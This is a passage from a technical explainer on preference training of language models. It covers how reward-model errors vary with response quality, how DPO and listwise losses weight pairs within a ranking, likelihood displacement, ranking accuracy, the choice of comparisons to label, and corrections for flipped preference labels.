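Their theory shows how this can happen even when a reward model is right most of the time. If errors are normally distributed and equally large at every level of quality, a higher score always means a better response on average. But if poor responses have larger errors, the highest scores can come mainly from poor responses. In simulations where errors grew as quality fell, best-of-N selection eventually got worse in four of six settings. In one of those four, the reward model still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

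For example, suppose that half the responses are good, with a true value of 1, and half are poor, with a true value of 0. Suppose also that the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for good responses and 1.5 for poor ones. The scorer ranks a good response above a poor one 74% of the time, but about 97% of the responses that score above 2.5 are poor. Only about one response in 40 scores that high, so such scores matter much more when a system chooses from hundreds of responses than when it ranks five.

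At the bottom, practically every response that the same scorer rates below −1.5 is poor, so its scores would be reliable enough for a developer who only needs a rejected response. But if the poor responses differed only slightly in quality, the large errors in their scores would make the order among them close to random. The lower stages of a full ranking depend on that order, and its unreliability resembles the survey pattern.

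### Wrong answers have more variable scores

Whether real reward models behave like this depends on how their errors vary with quality. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model, then compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers on three datasets.

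Correct answers had the higher average score in every dataset. Incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16 of 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, including all three datasets for five of the six reward models. The size of the difference varied greatly. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the variances were 2.2 for correct and 7.5 for incorrect answers on school mathematics problems, but 19 and 20 on harder problems answered by a weaker language model.

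Scores can vary more without being less accurate. Yano and colleagues label each answer only as right or wrong, but one wrong answer may contain a small slip in the last line while another is nonsense. A good reward model should score those two answers very differently. The larger variance could therefore reflect larger errors, greater real differences in quality, or both. Separating these explanations would require answers with known degrees of quality.

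For the highest scores the distinction matters less, because a wrong answer that outscores every correct one is a mistake whatever its cause. The highest of $n$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean, so the group with the larger spread eventually produces the top score. Yano and colleagues estimate that this happens at about

$$n^* \approx e^{d^2/(2g^2)}$$

where $d$ is how far the average score of correct answers lies above that of wrong ones, and $g$ is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers than for correct ones. Putting their averages for the school mathematics problems into this formula gives about 20 answers for one reward model, RAMO, and nearly 300 for a small Skywork model. These are rough figures, since individual problems differ and the formula is meant for large $n$. Preference datasets with four to nine responses per prompt fall below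 both, so extreme scores for wrong answers should affect them less often than they affect large-scale selection.

### Accuracy by rank position

No published study appears to report how accurately human annotators, AI judges or reward models order neighbouring responses at each rank, controlling for the difference in quality between them. The standard benchmarks don't collect the necessary data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives a reward model four responses, only one of them correct, and counts how often the correct one gets the highest score. The order of the three incorrect responses doesn't affect the result. The Ties prompts allow several correct answers but still have only two levels of quality, correct and incorrect.

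The survey pattern, in which rankings are noisier at the bottom than at the top, is untested for AI scorers. Devine's rankings were steadier at the bottom, but they measure only how consistently one older judge repeats its rankings. The greater variance among wrong answers is compatible with a noisier bottom but doesn't establish one. Even for human annotators, the evidence comes from surveys about buses, medical treatments and fruit, not from rankings of language model responses.

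The test with planted factual errors, suggested earlier for annotators, would also work for AI scorers. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the researcher needs to score each answer only once but must use many prompts. A judge should rank each set of answers many times in shuffled order, so that the researcher can estimate the squared bias, $p^2$, and the variance, $p(1-p)$, separately for each pair of neighbours. If only the variance were larger at the bottom of the ranking, a developer could reduce it by averaging repeated rankings. If the bias were larger there, averaging would make the wrong order look more certain, and treating the lower answers as tied would be safer.

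## How the choice of pairs changes what DPO learns

A wrong order among the lower-ranked answers does harm only if it changes how training adjusts the model. The size of that change depends on the developer's choice of pairs or loss function, and the developer can calculate it from the loss.

### The gradient for one pair

DPO trains a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, write $z = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the lead of the chosen response in implicit reward. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(z)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model stays fixed, so $z$ changes only through the trained model's two log probabilities, each multiplied by $\beta$. The chain rule gives

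$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket sets the direction of the step, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front of it is the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit rewards. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the factor is 0.5. The factor falls to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower.

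DPO gives a pair more weight in the gradient the more its label disagrees with the current implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. But the weighting also amplifies labelling errors. Once the model has learned the right order by an implicit-reward margin of 2, a mislabelled copy of the pair gets about seven times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

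### The loss for a whole ranking

To get a loss for a full ranking, Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit rewards in place of the values in the Plackett–Luce formula. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels at every stage, as it does for a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_s)\big)}{\sum_{j=s}^{K} \exp\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)}\right]$$

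With two responses this is the ordinary DPO loss. Differentiating it with respect to the implicit reward of response $y_i$ and reversing the sign gives the *push* on that response:

$$\text{push}_i = w_i - \sum_{s=1}^{\min(i,\,K-1)} p_i(s)$$

Here $p_i(s)$ is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that $y_i$ wins stage $s$, and $w_i$ is 1 if $y_i$ wins a stage and 0 if it is ranked last. The push on $y_i$ is its actual number of wins minus its expected number. The parameters move in the direction of $\beta$ times the sum, over all responses, of each push multiplied by the gradient of that response's log probability.

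The same rule holds for pairs, where the push on a response is the number of comparisons it won minus the number it was expected to win. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly shows that a single DPO training step makes a response more probable if its true winning probability exceeds the one the model currently implies. A response that never appears in the data provides no signal of its own.

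### The first update on five responses

In the running example of responses A to E, ranked in that order, all implicit rewards start at zero. Each response then has an expected win rate of one half in every pair and of $1/m$ at a stage with $m$ responses. The first pushes, in units of $\beta$, are:

| Construction | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
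| Highest against lowest | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Best against the rest, as four pairs | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best against the rest, as one choice | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Whole list (Plackett–Luce) | +0.80 | +0.55 | +0.22 | −0.28 | −1.28 |
| Top two of the list | +0.80 | +0.55 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

For example, B loses the first stage, where its expected share was 0.20, and wins the second, where it was 0.25. Its push under the whole-list loss is therefore $1 - 0.20 - 0.25 = 0.55$. The pattern of pushes within each row matters more than their overall size, because a developer can offset differences in size between rows with the learning rate.

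Suppose five responses are ranked from A (best) to E (worst). Training on all pairs spaces them evenly. C wins two pairs and loses two, so its wins and losses cancel to zero, whereas pairing only the highest with the lowest leaves C out. Pairing the best with each of the others pushes B down as hard as E, although B may be nearly as good as A.

The whole-list loss places 82% of its downward push on E. E loses four times, and its expected share of wins grows as fewer responses remain. The four shares are 0.20, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, which add up to a downward push of 1.28. The imbalance arises because the loss reads the ranking from best to worst. A loss that read it from worst to best would reverse the imbalance, with +1.28 for A and −0.80 for E.

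### What happens when two neighbours swap places

Suppose the scorer reverses two neighbouring responses. Under each construction, the push on each of the two changes by:

| Responses swapped | All pairs | Highest against lowest | Best against the rest (four pairs) | Whole list | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
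| D and E | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The whole-list loss is four times as sensitive to the order of the last two responses as to the order of the first two. Swapping A and B changes little because both win a stage in either order. Swapping D and E changes more because only the higher-ranked of the two wins a stage. The loss is therefore most sensitive at the bottom of the ranking, where surveys suggest people rank least reliably.

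With a top-two list, ranking errors matter most at the cutoff. The order of D and E no longer matters, but swapping B and C now changes their pushes by 1, because it decides which response wins the second stage. The same is true at the cutoff of any top-k list, so a top-k loss works best if the scorer can reliably tell the last ranked response from the best unranked one.

Pairing the highest-ranked response with the lowest-ranked one is also sensitive to a swap of D and E. The swap makes D the rejected response, so the whole downward push falls on D instead of E, even though the training pair is still in the right order.

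Random swaps do less harm over many prompts than these numbers suggest. If D and E are equally good and each comes last half the time, the average push on each is −0.78, so DPO treats them as tied. A reward model's repeated errors don't average out.

How far a response moves also matters. If a scorer puts E first by mistake, the whole-list push on E changes by 2.08, and every other response drops one place. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, compared large and small errors by corrupting rankings of four responses from UltraFeedback and training models on them. They then measured how well each model's implicit rewards reproduced correct rankings of other responses, using Kendall's tau. For Qwen3-8B:

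| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Whole-list loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| The two closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 |
| A lower response moved to first place in every ranking | 0.039 | 0.103 |

Swapping near-ties reduced the whole-list loss's correlation by about a ninth, while false winners reduced it by nearly three quarters. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the early stages, which they say dominate the likelihood. But the two kinds of corruption differ in severity as well as position, since reversing two nearly equal responses is hardly a mistake. A fairer test would compare errors of equal size at the top and bottom of the list.

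A different loss can also shift the sensitivity towards the top of the ranking. One of the losses that Tang and Feng derive weights each neighbouring pair by the number of responses ranked below the better of the two, so A against B counts four times as much as D against E when the gap in implicit reward is the same in both pairs.

### How the sensitivity changes during training

If A and B trade places under the whole-list loss, A still wins one stage, but it now also takes part in the second stage, without B. Its push therefore falls by the probability that the current implicit rewards give to choosing A from A, C, D and E, which is 1/4 at the start of training. If D and E trade places instead, the corresponding set for D contains only D, so its push falls by 1 throughout training.

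As training separates the responses, the probability for A rises towards 1. If the implicit rewards reach 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, swapping A and B changes A's push by 0.83, swapping B and C changes B's by 0.84, and swapping C and D changes C's by 0.88. The extra sensitivity at the bottom therefore occurs mainly early in training. Under all pairs, swapping neighbours changes their pushes by 1 throughout training.

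Whether a real run gets this far depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 between the implicit rewards of neighbours means that the ratio of their probabilities has changed about 22,000-fold, which for answers of 300 tokens is only about 3% per token. A developer who trains on each prompt once uses each ranking for only one update, so much of the training may happen while the implicit rewards are still close together.

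### When no set of scores fits every pair

If human preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the language model could represent any set of implicit rewards, different selections of pairs could lead to the same result, given enough independent judgements. DPO gives each response one score, so the log odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to those of A over C. But preferences can violate this rule even when everyone agrees on the order, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger model does not remove the resulting error.

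Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C each 73% of the time, so that the log odds are 1 in every case. The scores that DPO learns then depend on which pairs it trains on:

| Pairs in the training data | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| All three, equally often | 66% | 66% | 80% |
| A and C only | no information | no information | 73% |

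Training only on neighbouring pairs overstates how strongly people prefer A to C. Training on all three pairs gives a compromise that matches none of them. Noise that is not Gumbel-distributed and groups of annotators with different tastes can each produce preferences that break the rule.

The mix of pairs can also change what DPO learns when the policy can't set each response's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) simulated a policy over three responses whose probabilities depended on a single parameter, so that raising the first response's probability lowered that of the second, which was the best of the three. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO gave the best response a probability of 0.48. With fifty comparisons between the other two responses and only five for each remaining pair, that probability was 0.21, and the policy's average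 reward fell below its starting point.

The imbalance alone caused the reversal. A real language model has billions of parameters and would be less tightly constrained, but it also has to fit many prompts with the same parameters. Pairing the highest-ranked response with the lowest, or the best with each of the others, selects pairs unevenly, so either method could lead a limited model to a different compromise than training on all pairs would.

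### Why a chosen response can become less probable

The pushes in each row of the earlier table add up to zero, and none of the constructions determines the overall level of the implicit rewards. In the earlier DPO example with $\beta = 0.5$, training doubled the chosen response's probability and halved the rejected one's. The loss would be the same if training had halved the chosen response's probability and cut the rejected one's to an eighth.

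If each response had its own adjustable score, one step on one pair would always make the chosen response more probable. In a neural network the two responses share parameters, so raising one and lowering the other can interfere. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of their log probabilities. After a small step, the chosen response's log probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

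If the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is much larger, a DPO update makes both responses less probable. The lost probability has to go to other responses, including ones that no annotator has seen.

This fall in probability is called *likelihood displacement*, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven studies in connection with it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses also drop sharply on test data, and points to their similarity in meaning as an important cause.

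*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses and tracked where the probability went. When the chosen and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one. But displacement isn't always harmful, since the probability may also move to other good responses.

In reasoning tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong, a wider margin between the chosen and rejected responses may help little if the right answer does not become more probable. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found in its experiments that the implicit reward of chosen responses stopped growing late in DPO training, while that of rejected responses fell steeply. Some developers therefore add an ordinary likelihood term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Others penalise the model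 when that probability fails to rise, although *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that this penalty does not fix DPO's basic limitations.

The choice of pairs may also affect displacement. All pairs and the whole-list loss include comparisons between responses of nearly equal quality, while pairing the highest-ranked response with the lowest uses only the largest gap. If responses of similar quality also tend to have similar content, including the close comparisons could cause more displacement. But quality is only a rough guide to similarity, because a correct answer and an incorrect one may differ by a single digit.

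### Whether trained models rank pairs correctly

A model can reach a low DPO loss and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO for *ranking accuracy*, defined as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most models scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

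Part of this comes from the scoring method and has little to do with preferences. Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so a longer response tends to be less probable even if it is better. On one dataset, four models scored 40% to 42% when responses were ranked by total probability and 53% to 54% after correction for length. For UltraFeedback, the test also required all four responses to be in the right order, which random guessing would achieve one time in 24.

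The reference model explains much of the rest. Suppose that it gives the rejected response a log probability $c$ higher than the chosen one's. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the loss for that pair satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The DPO loss on a pair starts at 0.69. If the reference model favors the rejected response by a log-probability gap of $c = 50$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall below 0.007 before the trained model ranks the pair correctly. Long responses can easily differ by this much. Chen and colleagues trained three models on a dataset of human preferences and tracked individual pairs. In the Pythia 2.8B run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest.

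A later paper, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), describes the mechanism more precisely and calls it *premature satisfaction*. In its example, with $\beta = 1$, the reference model makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the chosen one. Once training has reduced this ratio to 2.7, the factor that scales the gradient has already fallen to 0.12, although the rejected response is still more probable. A better reference model helps only partly, because even a preference-trained one favoured the rejected response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Yuan and colleagues obtained better results by ignoring the reference model's preference in such pairs.

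Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add that even perfect training may leave a pair in the wrong order. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one, and let $\Delta r$ be the true reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective makes the chosen response more probable only if $c < \Delta r/\beta$. With $c = 5$, $\Delta r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, that policy still makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the chosen one.

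When the condition fails, the KL penalty that DPO and reinforcement learning share causes the wrong order. Yang and colleagues conclude instead that the two methods optimize different objectives, but their own formula gives the wrong order for the reinforcement-learning optimum too. Chen and colleagues estimated that perfect training would give the four models above ranking accuracies of 93% to 99% (median over values of $\beta$). The penalty therefore explains little of those models' shortfall, which arises mostly because training ends far from the optimum.

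Wills and colleagues propose a measure that fits DPO better. It counts how often training has raised the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's above its value in the reference model. They prove that a DPO loss close to the lowest possible guarantees a score close to the best possible on this measure. The guarantee doesn't cover which response in a pair has the higher probability, or the quality of what the model writes.

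Ranking accuracy is also an imperfect guide to quality. Chen and colleagues compared it with the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline response. Both rose early in training, but as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

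## Theory on which comparisons deserve more weight

When a developer trains on all pairs from a ranking, A over E and D over E count equally in the loss. They could be weighted differently for three reasons. Some comparisons are more likely to be right, some give more information about the responses' values, and errors in some do more harm to the final model. These reasons often conflict. In the running example, where the values range from 4 for A down to 0 for E, annotators put A above E 98% of the time, so the label is very reliable but too predictable to give much information about the values.

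### What one comparison teaches

Under the Bradley–Terry model with a scale of 1, if the better response wins with probability $p$, one comparison carries Fisher information of $p(1-p)$ about the gap between the two values. (The totals given earlier for rankings count both values, so an even pair scored 0.50 there and scores 0.25 here.)

| Value gap | Better response wins | Information about the gap | Information about a shared coefficient |
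|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |

For measuring the gap between two responses, one label on an equal pair gives more information than five labels on a pair whose scores differ by 3. Finding out which response is better, however, takes more labels when the gap is small. At a gap of 0.5, a majority vote needs about 43 independent labels to be right 95% of the time, while at a gap of 3 a single label is that reliable. Near-ties therefore give the most information per label only if a developer can average many such labels.

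The last column applies when a reward model calculates values from features that many responses share, rather than giving each response its own value. Suppose a response's value is one feature times a coefficient whose true size is 1. If two responses differ by $x$ in that feature, comparing them gives $x^2 p(1-p)$ of information about the coefficient, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. The information is close to zero when the responses are nearly identical and peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

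*Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing comparisons for reward models, similarly concludes from the full information matrix that the pairs should cover a wide range of feature differences and have win probabilities that are not too close to 0 or 1. The most useful near-ties are therefore between responses that differ a lot but are about equally good, such as a long, thorough answer and a short, clear one.

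An even split of votes can also mean that annotators missed a real difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model represents both cases as a small reward gap, and argues that subtle misalignment is among the differences annotators miss. The paper also shows that the model can reverse the order of two items even when a majority prefers the better item in every pair. For example, suppose A is the best item but its strengths are hard to see, so it beats B and C only 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 148 and A wins 102, so the fitted model ranks B first.

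### When one reward model supplies every label

Averaging labels works only if their errors are independent. Suppose two kinds of response differ in value by 0.2, so people prefer the better kind 55% of the time. With 10,000 independent labels, the standard error of that win rate is half a percentage point, so the order is clear.

Now suppose a reward model labels the same 10,000 pairs and overrates the worse kind of response by 0.5, perhaps because those responses are longer. If it makes no other errors, it gets every pair wrong, and adding more such pairs only strengthens the wrong preference. The formula $p(1-p)$ doesn't apply, because these labels aren't random.

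A bias of 0.5 can reverse only pairs whose true gap is smaller than 0.5. The near-ties that are most informative when labels come from many people are therefore also the pairs that a reward model's bias can most easily reverse. Errors that vary unpredictably from prompt to prompt average out over a large dataset, but errors tied to a recognisable feature, such as the bias toward hedging described earlier, do not. A developer with only one reward model therefore has more reason to prefer clear gaps. Using several scorers with different biases would make near-ties more useful again.

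### Where errors cost the final model most

Zhang and colleagues calculated how much harm a scorer's errors do at each level of quality. They consider the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective for an imperfect score $r = f(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. They assume that the true rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a response's reward is also its percentile. They also assume that the imperfect scores have the same even spread, so $f$ only rearranges the responses. The trained policy's average true reward is then

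$$\int_0^1 w(s)\, f^{-1}(s)\, ds, \qquad w(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Here $f^{-1}(s)$ is the true reward of the response that received score $s$, and $w(s)$ is its weight, which grows exponentially with the score. The KL divergence doesn't depend on $f$, so a bad scorer moves the policy as far from the reference model as a good one does, but towards worse responses.

At $1/\beta = 5$, the top tenth of scores gets 40% of the weight and the bottom tenth gets 0.4%. Dividing the scores into fifths, as a ranking of five roughly does, gives weights of 64%, 23%, 9%, 3% and 1%, from highest to lowest. Weaker optimisation makes the weights more even, so at $1/\beta = 1$ the top tenth gets 15% and the bottom tenth gets 6%.

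The harm also depends on how far the scorer misplaces a response. The formula gives these average true rewards:

| Scorer's error | $1/\beta = 5$ | $1/\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.807 | 0.950 |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 0.807 | 0.950 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.803 | 0.923 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 0.792 | 0.950 |
| Best half in reverse order | 0.632 | 0.550 |
| Best and worst tenths exchanged | 0.454 | 0.172 |

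Reversing the best tenth does little harm at $1/\beta = 5$, because every response the scorer misplaces is still among the best. Swapping the best and worst tenths does severe harm. When the best half is reversed, stronger optimisation lowers the true reward from 0.632 to 0.550, although the policy's score keeps rising.

Zhang and colleagues' curves show the same pattern. When the scorer misjudges the top responses, the win rate looks acceptable while the policy stays close to the reference model, but collapses as the policy moves further away. The win rate soon approaches the best achievable if the scorer orders only the top 10% correctly. Ordering the top 40% correctly is enough for near-optimal results at any distance they examined.

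The theorem assumes that responses with the same true reward always get the same score, which rules out random errors. It also depends on scores being evenly spread. If most scores bunch near the top, as many AI judges' ratings do, the good responses share the weight more evenly. The theorem concerns errors in the finished scorer, not in the labels used to train it. Comparing two poor responses might teach a reward model that invented facts are bad, which would also help it judge good responses. The theorem therefore doesn't show that comparing poor responses is useless.

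### An experiment with better judgement at the top

Zhang and colleagues tested whether accuracy among the best responses improves training. They used *rubrics*, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt and then revised to tell two strong responses apart. The strong responses came from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one condition and from a great one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in another. The most elaborate version used pairs of responses from 16 leading models.

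They trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on the rubric scores, then measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. They also checked how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of better and weaker responses, counting ties as errors:

| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, better responses | Accuracy, weaker responses |
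|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The clearest support for the theory comes from replacing the good pair with a great one. Accuracy rose on the better responses and fell slightly on the weaker ones, and win rates rose in all three areas. The last row fits the theory less well, because adding diversity raised the win rates again even though accuracy on the better responses fell.

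Excellent responses were less helpful for training an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. On the health prompts, the win rate was 26.8% when the reward model was trained on pairs of the policy's own responses, 22.4% with pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 30.7% with both. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's writing. High-quality pairs are therefore not necessarily the best training data for a reward model that has to judge a different model's responses.

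### Choosing which pairs to label

Han and colleagues start from a fixed budget of $n$ labels and a larger pool of unlabelled responses. For a pair $e$, let $g(e)$ be the gradient of its gap in implicit reward with respect to the model's parameters. A *design* $D$ gives the probability of choosing each pair. They then define two matrices:

$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\big[g(e)\,g(e)^\top\big], \qquad I = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

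$\Sigma_D$ measures how well the chosen pairs cover each direction in which the parameters could change, and $I$ measures how much a change in each direction alters what the model writes. The best design minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\dagger$ denotes a matrix inverse that leaves out directions no comparison can reveal. Han and colleagues prove that a constant times this quantity limits how far the DPO-trained policy falls short of the best value of the KL-regularised objective. They also prove that no other way of learning from the same pairs can push the average shortfall below a smaller constant times it. The developer doesn't know the best policy in advance, so the reference model takes its place in the calculation.

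If each response had its own parameter, the trace would be proportional to the average uncertainty about the gap between two responses drawn from the policy. Suppose a policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The best design then puts about 40% of the labels on each of the two pairs that include the common response and 20% on the pair of rare ones. Splitting the labels equally makes the trace only about 5% larger, so optimizing the design helps little in a case this simple.

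The criterion leaves out the value gap because the proofs replace $p(1-p)$ with constant upper and lower bounds. A near-tie and an obvious pair therefore count the same if their gradients are equal, even though a pair with a gap of 4 actually provides only a fourteenth as much information as an even pair.

In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the shortfall under Han and colleagues' design was 4% to 44% smaller than under a competing design called Dope, and 58% to 61% smaller than under ActiveDPO. They ran ActiveDPO in a single batch, although it was designed for repeated rounds of labelling. Choosing responses that the reference model was likely to produce worked poorly.

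They also tested the design on real language models. With GPT-2-large writing film reviews, they selected either 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts or one of the 28 possible pairs from each set of eight responses. In both cases, DPO achieved higher reward for the same KL divergence than it did with arbitrary pairs. With Pythia 2.8B, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing dialogue comparisons. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size.

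These models are small, and the tests don't include training on all pairs or on the highest and lowest responses. The theory also assumes independent Bradley–Terry labels, whereas pairs taken from one ranking are dependent.

### How much more data can help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit that holds whichever pairs a developer chooses in advance. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $q$. After $M$ comparisons, a policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference model can improve the average reward by at most

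$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If $q = 1$, the data limit is $3.9\sigma$ for 1,000 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000. The formula also suggests increasing the KL budget $K$ in step with $\log(qM)$, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

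The limit in the proof depends on the number of responses in the dataset, not the number of pairs. Splitting a ranking into all its pairs therefore doesn't raise the limit, although the extra comparisons may help identify the best response.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them for best-of-N selection. For the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the best gain fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ very closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), and $\log M$ almost as well (0.990). Growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse (0.803).

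They then repeated the test with Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The square-root-logarithmic curve still fitted well, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963. They increased $M$ by adding prompts and always used 300 pairs per prompt, so the results don't show whether a developer should use extra labels for new prompts or for longer rankings.

### Correcting for flipped labels

A developer who can't get cleaner labels can change the loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded preference has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on the recorded pair and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with its labels exchanged. Their method, rDPO, minimises

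$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the unflipped labels. An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two terms instead of subtracting one, and doesn't have this property.

DPO's gradient factor, $\sigma(-z)$ for a chosen response that leads by $z$ in implicit reward, becomes $\sigma(-z) - \varepsilon$ for cDPO and $\sigma(-z) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for rDPO. At a flip rate of 20%, this gives:

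| Lead of the chosen response | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | DPO weighted by $\sigma(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

With cDPO, training stops widening the gap once it reaches 1.39, but with rDPO it never stops, because the factor never falls below 0.33. The rDPO correction strengthens the update from every label, right or wrong, and depends on right labels outnumbering wrong ones across similar pairs. A flexible model that memorises individual pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the gap on a mislabelled pair.

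Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which preference labels are flipped. Matching the noise-free bound takes 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%. In their experiments on film reviews and dialogue, rDPO held up better than DPO and cDPO under heavy noise. Their theory assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

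Other methods give each pair its own weight. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the flip probability varies between pairs. A pair with a flip probability of 0.5 gets no weight, and a higher probability reverses the direction of the update.

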